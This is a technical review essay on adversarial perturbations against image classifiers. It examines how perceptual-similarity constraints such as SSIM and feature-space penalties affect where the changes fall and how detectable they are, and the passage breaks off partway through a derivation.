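# Perceptual-similarity constraints on adversarial image perturbations: where the changes fall, how detectable they are, and what they explain

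## Adversarial perturbations and measures of visual similarity

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, chosen to make that answer wrong. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classification. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see.

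Calling a perturbation small requires a measure of its size, and most researchers have used one based only on pixel differences. Others add or substitute a measure meant to track how alike two pictures look. They disagree about whether the perturbation then falls on the object in the picture or somewhere else, and whether it becomes harder to detect.

### How the search works

Write $x$ for the original picture, $x'$ for the altered one, $i$ for the original label and $C_j(x')$ for the score of class $j$. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, define the margin as

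$$M_i(x') = C_i(x') - \max_{j \neq i} C_j(x').$$

If a classifier scores a photograph 7 for "bird", 4 for "plane" and 1 for "kite", the margin is 3, the difference between the score for "bird" and the next-highest score. When the margin falls below zero, the label has changed. The search for a perturbation usually follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to lower the margin and how quickly the margin would fall. The search takes many small steps and keeps each pixel within the valid range, here 0 to 1.

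Without some restraint the search could simply turn the bird into a plane. The constrained form sets a budget $\varepsilon$ on a distance $D$:

$$\min_{x'} M_i(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, use a close variant that raises the classifier's training loss instead of lowering the margin. The penalty form has no hard limit and puts a price on distance:

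$$\min_{x'} \; (M_i(x') - T)^2 + \lambda D(x, x').$$

Here $T$ is a target margin below zero and $\lambda$ is the weight on the distance term. Carlini and Wagner instead put a weight, $c$, on the misclassification term, so a larger $c$ makes distance matter less. On handwritten digits, their attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the higher values caused more distortion than necessary. They therefore search for the smallest $c$ that works, using bisection.

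Authors often treat the penalty and constrained forms as interchangeable. This is correct in one direction, because a picture that minimises the penalty form and lies at distance $r$ from the original also solves the constrained problem with budget $r$. If another picture within distance $r$ had a lower margin loss, its total would also be lower, and the first picture would not minimise the penalty form.

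The other direction can fail. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, points out that in non-convex problems no fixed weight produces some of the constrained solutions. Suppose three candidate pictures lie at distances 0, 1 and 2, with margin losses 4, 3 and 0. A distance budget of 1 selects the middle one. Under the penalty form, the middle picture beats the nearest only if $\lambda$ is below 1 and beats the farthest only if $\lambda$ is above 3, so no value of $\lambda$ selects it. Neural networks give non-convex problems, and nobody can rule out such gaps in advance.

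Letting the weight change during the search helps. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the classical method, which solves a series of unconstrained problems whose solutions approach the constrained one. The convergence guarantee depends on solving each problem properly, which is hard with a deep network. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adapts a refinement of this method into a single framework for finding minimal perturbations under several distances. With a fixed weight, the final distance can vary from picture to picture. Two attacks that use different measures may therefore also change the picture by different amounts, and that alone could change where the perturbation falls.

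### Measuring size pixel by pixel

The usual distances are Lp norms of the difference $\delta = x' - x$:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_k |\delta_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes and L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length. L∞, the limit for large $p$, is the largest single change. L0 counts the pixels that changed at all, and is a norm only by courtesy. Three changes to a four-pixel picture show how they differ:

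| Change to each pixel | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three perturbations have the same L2 norm. An L0 or L1 budget favours the first and an L∞ budget favours the last, so the choice of norm shapes a perturbation even without a perceptual constraint. None of the four norms takes account of where a pixel sits, so rearranging the changes across the image leaves every norm the same, though the image may look quite different.

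The last row is a uniform brightness shift. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, applied such a shift to a photograph of boats, and made other copies with blurring, JPEG compression and other distortions. They tuned each distortion to nearly the same mean squared error, 210 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255, and so to nearly the same L2 distance. The shift changes every pixel by about 14.5 grey levels, so L0 is as large as it can be, and L2 is about 14.5 for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The photograph is still plainly the same, only slightly brighter or darker, so two pictures can look alike without a small L2 distance between them. The blurred and compressed copies look much worse at the same distance, so an L2 limit loose enough to allow the brightness shift also allows them.

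The L∞ distance is only 0.057 for this shift, but it can be large for small rotations and translations. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) uses these transformations to make the same point. Two slightly moved colour thumbnails in the paper still look like the originals, yet differ from them by at least 0.87 in L∞, out of a possible 1, and in at least 3,010 of 3,072 values.

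Their main contribution is to test the converse, whether a small norm is sufficient. They asked 399 people to label small pictures. One group saw the originals, another saw adversarial examples meant to look unchanged, and a third saw pictures altered, with changes of comparable norm, to mislead people as well as the classifier. In the L0 study, a team member made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average. The L2 and L∞ studies used colour thumbnails of animals and vehicles, with distances of 6 and 0.1 respectively.

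| Norm | Correct labels, originals | Meant to look unchanged | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Sharif and colleagues limit this finding to what a budget permits and do not conclude that earlier attacks were visible. A tighter budget might be enough to keep the images similar, though it might also leave no room for a successful attack. Asking people to label images is also a lenient test of similarity, since a person can name a picture correctly and still see that somebody has tampered with it.

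L0, L1 and L2 distances can be poor measures of visual similarity even without adversarial perturbations. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) found a 7 and a 9 in the MNIST dataset that were only 3.21 apart in L2. In that comparison, all three distances were smaller between digits of different classes than between a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

### Measures meant to track appearance

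The structural similarity index, or SSIM, comes from the same paper as the boats. Wang and colleagues reasoned that people look at pictures for the structure of objects, which does not depend on how brightly the scene is lit. For two matching patches $a$ and $b$ the index multiplies a comparison of brightness, one of contrast and one of structure. In its common form, which Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, also use, the last two merge:

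$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2 m_a m_b + C_1}{m_a^2 + m_b^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2 v_{ab} + C_2}{v_a + v_b + C_2}.$$

Here $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the patches' mean pixel values, $v_a$ and $v_b$ their variances, and $v_{ab}$ their covariance. The constants, $C_1 = 0.01^2$ and $C_2 = 0.03^2$ for pixels between 0 and 1, keep the fractions stable in dark or flat patches. Identical patches score 1, and a patch with its contrast reversed can score below zero.

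A uniform shift doesn't change the variances or covariance, so it affects only the first fraction. For a patch with mean 0.5, the shift in the boat photograph makes that fraction about 0.994. For a dark patch with mean 0.1, the same brightening makes it 0.91, which fits the fact that people notice relative changes in light more than absolute ones.

Wang and colleagues calculate the SSIM index in a window of 11 by 11 pixels that slides across the picture, giving the most weight to the centre of the window. The scores from all the positions form an SSIM map, which shows where the damage is, and their average is the score for the whole picture. The shifted boats score 0.990, the blurred ones 0.705 and the compressed ones 0.695. In another test, Wang and colleagues held the squared error fixed and searched for the pictures with the highest and lowest SSIM scores, which ranged from −0.54 to 0.93.

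Hameed and György found a similar contrast among attacks. Two adversarial versions of a handwritten 3 had nearly equal L1, L2 and L∞ distances, with L2 distances of 2.69 and 2.67. The version that was almost unrecognisable scored 0.39, while the one that was still easy to read scored 0.58.

SSIM can also fail. Sharif and colleagues report a score of 0.36 for a slightly shifted picture of a horse. They also swapped the faces of two actors and got 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a copy of the original with added noise. Because the score is an average over the image, it can be high even when the important part of the picture has changed.

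The other main family compares pictures inside a neural network. Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, wanted to train networks that redraw photographs, and pixel distances served them badly: shift a picture by one pixel and it looks the same, but the pixel distance can be large. So they passed both pictures through VGG-16, a network already trained to classify, and compared its activations. If $\phi_j(x)$ denotes the activations of layer $j$, with $C_j$ channels on a grid of $H_j$ by $W_j$ positions, their perceptual loss is

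$$\frac{1}{C_j H_j W_j}\,\|\phi_j(x') - \phi_j(x)\|_2^2.$$

The choice of layer strongly affects how closely a matched picture resembles the original. When Johnson and colleagues searched for pictures that matched an original in an early layer, the results were visually indistinguishable from it. Matching in a higher layer preserved the content and layout but not the colour, texture or exact shape.

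Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, turned this idea into a calibrated distance, LPIPS. It rescales the activations at each position to unit length, giving $u$, and multiplies each channel by a weight $w$. It then averages the squared differences over positions and adds up the layers:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{k=1}^{N_l} \big\| w_l \odot \big(u_{l,k}(x') - u_{l,k}(x)\big) \big\|_2^2.$$

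Layer $l$ has $N_l$ positions, numbered by $k$, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. The weights come from human judgements, of which the team collected 484,000. In the main task, people saw a small patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. By the paper's scoring, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Ordinary classification networks without fitted weights scored 67.0% to 68.9%, compared with 63.1% for SSIM and 63.2% for plain L2.

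SSIM clearly beat measures based on squared error when Wang and colleagues tested it on 344 compressed pictures, but it did no better than L2 on the wider mix of distortions that Zhang and colleagues used, which included warps and shifts. Neither team tested pictures optimised to fool a classifier, so a measure that matches human judgements of blur or compression well may not do so for adversarial perturbations.

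### Small, sparse, concentrated and hard to detect

Papers on this subject tend to conflate four properties. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), for instance, describes an Lp norm as a "measurement of detectability as a surrogate for human perception", which joins size to detection. The properties can easily vary separately, whether or not the change fools any particular classifier. For example, a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels might show a bird that covers exactly half the frame.

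Raising every pixel by one grey level out of 255 is a small change, with an L2 length of 0.39, and nobody will see it. It is not at all sparse, and half of it falls on the bird only because the bird covers half the image. Turning a single pixel of white sky black is as sparse as a change can be and misses the bird, but its L2 length is 1, more than twice that of the first change. Darkening the whole bird by 0.1 concentrates the change entirely on the object, but it alters 5,000 pixels and has an L2 length of about 7.

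In an intermediate case, called semi-sparse, a perturbation concentrates most of its change in a few pixels and changes the rest very slightly. L0 counts those slight changes in full, so the perturbation can look sparse and still have the largest possible L0. Elliott and colleagues use the term for their own perturbations, which they describe as highlighting objects and leaving the background unaltered.

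How detectable a change is depends on who or what is checking for it. Suppose software had saved the bird photograph using only even grey values. Adding one grey level to a thousand pixels would leave it looking the same, but a program that checks for odd values would detect the change. Brightening the whole photograph by 15 levels is a far larger change, but a viewer without the original would mistake it for a longer exposure.

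A detector labels an input as clean or adversarially perturbed. Its detection rate means little without its false positive rate, the share of clean pictures it flags, because a detector that flags everything never misses an attack. Measuring how concentrated a perturbation is also requires a reference, such as an outline of the object drawn by a person or a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the classifier's decision. The outline and the map may differ, since a classifier may recognise a bird partly by the branch under it.

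### What researchers disagree about

Elliott and colleagues believe that a perceptual constraint makes perturbations meaningful. A small, well-chosen change to the input of a deep network can grow enormously as it passes through the layers, and they argue that ordinary attacks exploit this growth. Penalising changes in the network's internal features prevents this, so the search has to alter the object itself. Pochimireddy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a limit on SSIM. If they are right, a perturbation could serve as a counterfactual explanation, which explains a decision by giving the smallest change to the input that would have altered it.

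People notice a change less where the picture is already busy. SSIM partly reproduces this, since the same added contrast lowers the SSIM score less in a high-contrast patch than in a smooth one. An attack constrained by such a measure is therefore likely to put its changes in rough texture, whether in a bird's feathers or in the leaves behind it. Some researchers design attacks to do this. The location of the changes would then show where people are less sensitive to them, and would be weak evidence about what the classifier relies on.

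Perceptual constraints may also have no general effect, with the outcome depending on the similarity measure and the size of the perturbation. A penalty on early layers keeps the image close to its original pixels, while one on higher layers leaves colour and texture freer to change. A perturbation just large enough to cross the decision boundary may also change different parts of the image than a much larger one would. Two experiments could therefore get opposite results and both be correct.

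## Penalising changes in the network's internal features

When an adversarial perturbation is the smallest edit that stops a classifier from labelling an image "bird", it usually doesn't fall on the bird. Elliott and colleagues think this is because disrupting the network takes a smaller edit than altering the bird. They proposed a perceptual loss as the remedy in *Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) and published a revised version in 2021 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

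### Why small changes have large effects

Elliott and colleagues wanted to know how two common explanations for adversarial perturbations fit together. One, which they credit to Goodfellow, requires only that an image have many pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear classifier gives each value a weight of plus or minus 0.1, shifting every value by 0.001 in the right direction lowers the score by about 15, and nobody could see the change. This explains perturbations spread thinly over the whole picture, but not attacks that succeed by changing a few pixels, or even one.

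The other explanation is the network's depth. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Where that function is close to linear, the effects of the layers multiply, so the response to a fixed change in the input can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Researchers call this exploding gradients and know it mainly as a problem in training.

Elliott and colleagues mostly use VGG19, which has sixteen convolutional layers. If each layer stretched one pattern of pixel changes by a factor of 1.5 and left another the same size, the stretched pattern would end up about 657 times its original size. An attack that follows the gradient will produce such stretched patterns, because they lower the margin most for each unit of change in the pixels.

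Elliott and colleagues add that these patterns lead away from natural images. The true label changes smoothly among natural images, and a well-trained classifier should roughly follow it. Other researchers had used a generative model to keep the search among natural images, but in 2021 Elliott and colleagues considered this infeasible even for ImageNet thumbnails. A penalty on squared feature changes is much easier to use because it doesn't require a description of what natural images look like. At the sixteenth layer, the penalty for the stretched pattern is more than 400,000 times the penalty for the other pattern when both change the pixels by the same amount.

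Newer networks show some evidence of this growth. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) studied a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and passes them through layers that exchange information between patches. They compared the network's internal representations of 500 pictures with those of adversarial copies. In the first three of twelve layers, the representations were nearly the same, with 80–100% of patch representations above 0.8 in cosine similarity. The representations became less similar in the middle layers and differed sharply in the last three.

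Their attack matches the final representation to that of a different picture, so the large difference at the end is partly built in. The small change in the early layers is the more useful result. The team also tried a defence that finds the neurons important only for adversarial copies and scales their activations down to a tenth. This brought accuracy on adversarial examples to 77.8% without any retraining. Damping the difference as it grows inside a network can therefore undo much of an attack, though the experiment didn't test where the perturbations fall in the picture.

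### The objective

The objective of Elliott and colleagues adds one term to the penalty form:

$$\min_{x'} \; (M_i(x') - T)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \big\| C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \big\|_2^2 + \lambda \,\|x' - x\|_2^2.$$

Here $C^{(l)}(x)$ denotes the activations of layer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers the user chooses to penalise. In their main experiments, Elliott and colleagues used a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet and set $T = -2$, $\lambda' = 10000$ and $\lambda = 1$.

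The squared margin error pulls the margin towards $T$. A photograph with a margin of 3 starts with an error of 5, which costs 25, and pushing the margin below −2 would bring no further gain. (The 2019 version describes $T$ as greater than zero. This must be a slip, since a positive target would leave the label unchanged, and the published version corrects it.)

The middle term differs from the perceptual loss of Johnson and colleagues in two ways. One is that the formula above doesn't divide by the size of each layer, so larger layers count for more. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the first layer of VGG19 has about 3.2 million activations and the last convolutional layer has about 100,000.

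The other difference, which matters more to the argument, is that Elliott and colleagues use the classifier under attack instead of a separate network, because the growth they want to suppress takes place in the classifier. A separate network would penalise the patterns that it amplifies itself, which may not be the ones the classifier amplifies. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tried both arrangements, calling attacks that use the classifier self-bounded and attacks that use a separate network externally bounded.

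The last term is the ordinary L2 penalty. At these weights, it has little influence except on patterns that barely change the features. A pattern that grows by a factor $j$ adds $10000j^2 + 1$ to the penalty per unit of squared pixel change, so the feature term is larger than the L2 term whenever $j$ is above 0.01.

*Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* minimises the sum with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the objective's curvature as well as its slope. After every iteration, it clips the pixel values, in most experiments to the range found in the original picture. The weights vary by task. Elliott and colleagues used $T = -10$ and $\lambda' = 1000$ for a VGG16 network that can give a picture several labels, and set both weights to 1 for colour thumbnails.

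### Which layers to penalise

The penalty has to stop some way below the output. The 2019 version notes that penalising every layer would leave the perturbation too constrained to alter the classifier's response. For example, the photograph discussed earlier scores 7 for "bird" and 4 for "plane". The smallest change that closes this gap lowers "bird" by 1.5 and raises "plane" by 1.5, a total squared change of 4.5. If the penalty covered the scores themselves, with $\lambda' = 10000$, the penalty for this change would be 45,000. The search could reduce the margin term by at most 25, so it would leave the picture almost untouched.

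Below that point, Elliott and colleagues report that extending the penalty to higher layers makes the perturbation more compact. They illustrate this with one photograph of a bird, first with no penalty and then penalising layers 0–2, 0–4, 0–6 and 0–12. The changes move closer to the bird as more layers are penalised. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021) released code that includes a notebook for reproducing the figure.

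They also measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They mapped where each perturbation's changes were largest, drew a box round the largest connected region, and compared it with a box round the labelled object. The object counted as missed if the boxes' overlap was less than half of the total area they covered. The layers in this table are VGG19's ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero after a matrix operation and are numbered from 0.

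| Layers penalised | Share of objects missed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% |
| 0–3 | 48.3% |
| 0–7 | 44.4% |
| 0–13 | 45.6% |
| 4–8 | 42.5% |
| 8–13 | 51.7% |
| 13 | 57.4% |

Adding layers from the bottom up helps until about layer 7, then makes little difference. The best range is in the middle, and the top layer alone gives the worst result in the study. A plausible reason is that the earliest layers have not yet amplified the perturbation much, while the highest are so close to the scores that penalising them also hinders the change of label. In a different test, which requires only a single point on the object, high layers alone did best.

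*Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* concludes that the method clearly beats having no penalty, whichever layers it covers. It bases this on a comparison with DeepFool, a different attack, which missed 57% of objects. For the published version, Elliott and colleagues also ran their own objective without the perceptual loss, which missed 50% on 2,000 photographs with boxes drawn the same way. Against that fairer baseline, most ranges of layers still do better, but penalising layer 0 alone or layer 13 alone does worse than no penalty.

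### A linear version

When the perturbation is small, a linear approximation shows what the feature penalty does to it. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, $M_0$ for the original margin and $g$ for the gradient of the margin. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the features, a matrix that gives the change in each feature per unit change in each pixel, with all the chosen layers stacked together. The objective becomes

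$$(M_0 + g^\top \delta - T)^2 + \lambda' \|J\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to $\delta$ is zero, which gives

$$(\lambda I + \lambda' J^\top J)\,\delta = -r\,g, \qquad r = M_0 + g^\top\delta - T.$$

The number $r$ is the margin error that remains. It affects the length of the perturbation and not its direction, so

$$\delta \;\propto\; -(\lambda I + \lambda' J^\top J)^{-1} g.$$

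Without the feature penalty, the matrix is $\lambda I$ and the perturbation follows the gradient. Adding the penalty shrinks the perturbation along patterns that the features amplify. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar result for an attack with a hard limit on feature distance and no pixel penalty. The best small step is then proportional to $(J^\top J)^{-1}$ times the gradient. The matrix $J^\top J$ is too large to invert in practice, so they approximate the step with the conjugate gradient method.

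As an example with invented numbers, suppose an image has two pixels and let $J = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, so that the features amplify the first pixel tenfold and leave the second unchanged. Let $g = (2, 1)$ and $\lambda = \lambda' = 1$, and suppose the margin must fall by 1. With the penalty, the matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(101, 2)$, and its inverse turns $g$ into $(0.020, 0.5)$. Scaling this vector so that the margin falls by 1 gives the second row of the table, which lists absolute values.

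| | First pixel | Second pixel | L2 length | Change in features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature penalty | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 4.00 |
| With feature penalty | 0.037 | 0.927 | 0.927 | 1.00 |

With the penalty, the perturbation is about twice as long but changes the features only a quarter as much. It is also more concentrated, with 99.8% of the squared change in one pixel, compared with 80% without the penalty. The first pixel still changes a little, because smooth penalties of this kind shrink changes without setting them to exactly zero.

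This example is also the best argument for calling the new perturbation more meaningful. The margin depends on the pixels only through the features, and it falls by 0.2 for each unit of the first feature and by 1 for each unit of the second. The later layers therefore rely mainly on the second feature. The first pixel dominated the ordinary perturbation only because the earlier layers had multiplied it by ten. Once the penalty offsets that amplification, the perturbation follows what the rest of the network relies on. However, the penalty offsets amplification only up to the last penalised layer, and the attack can still exploit any that occurs after it.

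$T$ has to be negative because with $T = 0$ the search would always stop while the margin was still positive. With the same numbers, an original margin of 1 and $T = -2$, the search ends with a margin of −1.5 without the feature penalty and −0.05 with it, which only just changes the label. Raising $\lambda'$ to 10 leaves the margin at 0.74 and the label unchanged.

### Whether the amplified changes are in the background

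The formula does not refer to objects. The penalty moves the change onto the bird if the second pixel belongs to the bird and the first to the leaves behind it, and off the bird into the leaves if the positions are reversed. The perceptual loss does what Elliott and colleagues say only if the background directions are the highly amplified ones, relative to how much the later layers rely on them. The exploding-gradient argument gives no reason to expect this. One could as easily guess the opposite, since training might make the features especially sensitive to birds.

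The illustration is also unusually simple because each feature depends on a single pixel, while real features combine many. If the network instead amplifies the difference between two neighbouring pixels tenfold and leaves their common brightness alone, with the other numbers unchanged, the penalised perturbation is about (0.335, 0.330). This is more evenly spread than the original (0.4, 0.2), so penalising features can smooth a perturbation instead of concentrating it.

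Elliott and colleagues would probably answer that the amplified patterns lead away from natural images. They may well be right, but an image can become unnatural without any change to its background, for example if faint static is added to the bird's wing. Rearranging the leaves would change the background and still leave the image natural.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, treat these as separate conditions. They prove that a model's gradient lies along the surface of natural images exactly when the model is relatively insensitive to small noise that moves an image off that surface. To relate this to the object, they divide each picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. The gradient of an ideal classifier then lies entirely in the signal. If the background carries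 no information about the label, the signal is the object. They warn that with many classes and varied pictures there may be no distractor, because backgrounds correlate with particular labels. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, looks like such a case.

The failures that Elliott and colleagues report fit this warning. In a photograph of a tricycle, the map also highlights the children near it. For a rain barrel it highlights the pipes, and for an alp, the people standing in front. *Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* adds the legs behind a lawnmower and the torso of a man playing a guitar, and suggests that such things often appear together and support the classification.

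If that is right, the map correctly shows what the classifier relies on but not where the tricycle is, so it would still be useful as an explanation. Alternatively, the penalty may have pushed the change onto the children because the features happened to amplify changes there less than changes to the tricycle. The pictures alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but painting out the children and checking whether the tricycle's score falls would help.

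### How strong the evidence for "semi-sparse" is

The evidence that the perturbations are semi-sparse and leave the background unchanged is mainly pictures, many of them persuasive. In one, the changes fall on a butterfly rather than the bright flowers around it, and in another they fall on a dragonfly against a busy fern. Some of the examples were deliberately chosen to be hard, from photographs where the unpenalised perturbation had missed the object.

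Neither version of the paper counts changed pixels or gives the share of the perturbation that falls inside the object. The maps can't replace these measurements because they hide faint changes. To draw the maps, Elliott and colleagues square the change at each pixel, average over the colour channels and blur the result. Squaring makes a pixel that changed ten times as much look a hundred times as bright, so a faint change across the whole background would look black. The box test also misses changes scattered elsewhere, since it uses only the largest connected region.

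The 2019 version allows a rough check. In its test of whether a detector could catch the perturbations, on thumbnails with 3,072 values each, it reports an L2 length of 0.266 and a largest single change of 0.0225. A perturbation with those norms must alter at least 140 values, because fewer changes of that size could not add up to the length. The corresponding minimum is about 72 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no perceptual loss, and about 2,200 for projected gradient descent, a common attack with an L∞ budget. The true counts could be far higher, but these minimums rule out the possibility that the perceptual perturbation is sparse because it consists of a few large changes, at least to a greater degree than Carlini and Wagner's.

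Elliott and colleagues partly concede this. They conclude that both explanations of adversarial perturbations are partly right, since even with the penalty one can get a new label by "slightly altering a large number of pixels". That is hard to reconcile with an unaltered background. It would be fairer to say that the penalty often moves the larger changes onto the object, while the smaller ones may be anywhere.

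### Feature penalties in recent work

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent challenge to the choice of features. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, they argue that an ordinary classifier's features share its weaknesses, so a search can keep a penalty on them low and still produce a meaningless change. They sum the same $J^\top J$ matrices over several layers, dividing each by its layer's size, to get their distance, but they use features from a separate ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Their search stays among pictures that an image generator can produce. It starts with a path from the original image to a real example of the target class, then gradually pulls the end of the path back towards the original.

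On photographs of animal faces, the team compared the new method with an earlier one that uses the ordinary final-layer features of the classifier under study. The new method changed the label in 95% of cases and the earlier one in 94%. The average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.24 for the new method and 0.59 for the earlier one. On a score of how clearly the result sits among real examples of the new class, the new method got 0.74 and the earlier one 0.05. Because the methods also differ in their starting points and paths, these gaps don't show how much the features contributed.

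Zaher and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, drawing paths between pairs of pictures and changing only the distance measure. Ordinary ResNet-50 features gave better transitions than pixel distance but still produced fading, shifts in lighting and abrupt changes of class. Robust features largely removed these flaws. This part of the evidence is visual, like that of Elliott and colleagues.

Their study also measured how penalising feature changes too heavily lowers the success rate. They place the weight on the classification term, so a small weight means a relatively heavy feature penalty. At a weight of 0.0001, only 37% of the results ended in the target class, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.05. At a weight of 4, 87% did, but the average distance rose to 0.51. Starting at 0.0001 and multiplying the weight by five every 50 steps put 95% in the target class, more than either fixed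 weight, at a distance of 0.21.

Another objection is that a learned distance is itself hard to interpret. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports LPIPS distances when evaluating its results, but leaves LPIPS out of the search because it is a black box and the method is meant to be fully transparent. The objection has less force against Elliott and colleagues, who take their features from the classifier they want to explain, but their explanation still depends on activations that nobody can easily interpret.

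Work on transformers has mostly tried to increase changes in features rather than penalise them. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains a generator to push the features of the altered picture away from those of the original, within a fixed budget, so that the perturbation also fools networks the attacker can't access. This fits the idea that ordinary attacks are strong because they disrupt features. But neither this paper nor the transformer study by Islam and colleagues tested whether penalising feature changes would move the perturbation onto the object. The direct evidence about location still comes from VGG networks.

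## Constraining structural similarity

Elliott and colleagues took their perceptual measure from the classifier under attack, so their results may depend on the peculiarities of one network. SSIM, by contrast, is a fixed formula that doesn't use a network. Pochimireddy and colleagues concluded that a perturbation can stay imperceptible while changing only the regions of a picture that matter for classification, provided the search is required to keep SSIM high. Their preprint dates from 2021 and the journal version from 2023.

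Their evidence is a test on ImageNet photographs. But the SSIM formula already predicts much about where the changes should fall, based on local contrast as well as the classifier.

### Splitting SSIM in two

Call SSIM's brightness fraction $S_1$ and its fraction for contrast and structure $S_2$. A limit on their product is awkward for a search, so Pochimireddy and colleagues limit each fraction separately. In outline, their problem is

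$$\max_{x'} \; \nabla L(x)^\top (x'-x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_1(x,x') \ge 1-\varepsilon_1^2, \quad S_2(x,x') \ge 1-\varepsilon_2^2.$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's training loss, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the tolerances. The formula uses a linear approximation of the loss, which is accurate for small changes. Each limit defines a convex set, so a straight line between any two permitted pictures passes only through permitted pictures. Because the objective is linear and the set is convex, any local optimum the search finds is also the best permitted picture.

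The split comes from Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*. They proved that each fraction gives convex sets over the range that matters, but could not prove this for a single measure combining the two. To check how much the separation loses, they compared SSIM with a distance that adds the two shortfalls. The correlation was 0.967 on 1,700 distorted pictures, and 0.994 for the most common distortions, such as noise, blur and compression. These distortions leave local brightness almost unchanged, so $S_2$ accounts for nearly all of the change in SSIM.

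If a photograph has an average grey level of 100 out of 255, requiring $S_1 \ge 0.99$ keeps the perturbed image's average between about 87 and 115. $S_2$ covers everything else in the perturbation.

### One window over the whole picture

Suppose first that a single window covers the entire image. Write $a$ for the original with its mean subtracted and $b$ for the altered picture with its own mean subtracted. Otero, La Torre and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging*, show that for such pictures the shortfall in SSIM is a squared distance divided by a measure of total contrast:

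$$1 - S_2 = \frac{\|b-a\|_2^2}{\|a\|_2^2 + \|b\|_2^2 + c_2}.$$

The constant $c_2$ is the usual $C_2$ multiplied by the number of pixels. The constraint requires this fraction to be at most $\varepsilon^2$ (dropping the subscript). Multiplying out, dividing by $1-\varepsilon^2$ and writing $\eta = 1/(1-\varepsilon^2)$ gives

$$\|b\|_2^2 - 2\eta\, a^\top b + \|a\|_2^2 \le c_2\,\eta\,\varepsilon^2.$$

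Adding $(\eta^2-1)\|a\|_2^2$ to both sides completes the square on the left:

$$\|b - \eta a\|_2^2 \le (\eta^2-1)\|a\|_2^2 + c_2\,\eta\,\varepsilon^2.$$

The permitted pictures therefore form a ball centred at $\eta a$, the original with slightly more contrast. The right-hand side is the squared radius.

The appendix of Pochimireddy and colleagues' paper has $\eta^2\|a\|_2^2$ where it should have $(\eta^2-1)\|a\|_2^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the constraint requires $S_2 = 1$, so $b$ must equal $a$ and the radius must be zero, but the printed formula gives a radius of $\|a\|_2$.

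It also allows a flat grey picture at every tolerance, since $b = 0$ lies exactly $\eta\|a\|_2$ from the centre. For a photograph whose pixels have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the flat picture's true $S_2$ score is 0.02. Otero and colleagues give an inequality for the case $c_2 = 0$ that rearranges into the ball with the corrected radius. The error may be only in the printed paper, and it affects the length of the attack's step but not its direction.

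Finding the best picture in a ball for a linear objective takes no search at all. One starts at the centre and goes as far as possible along the gradient. With $R$ for the corrected radius and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with its mean subtracted, the solution is

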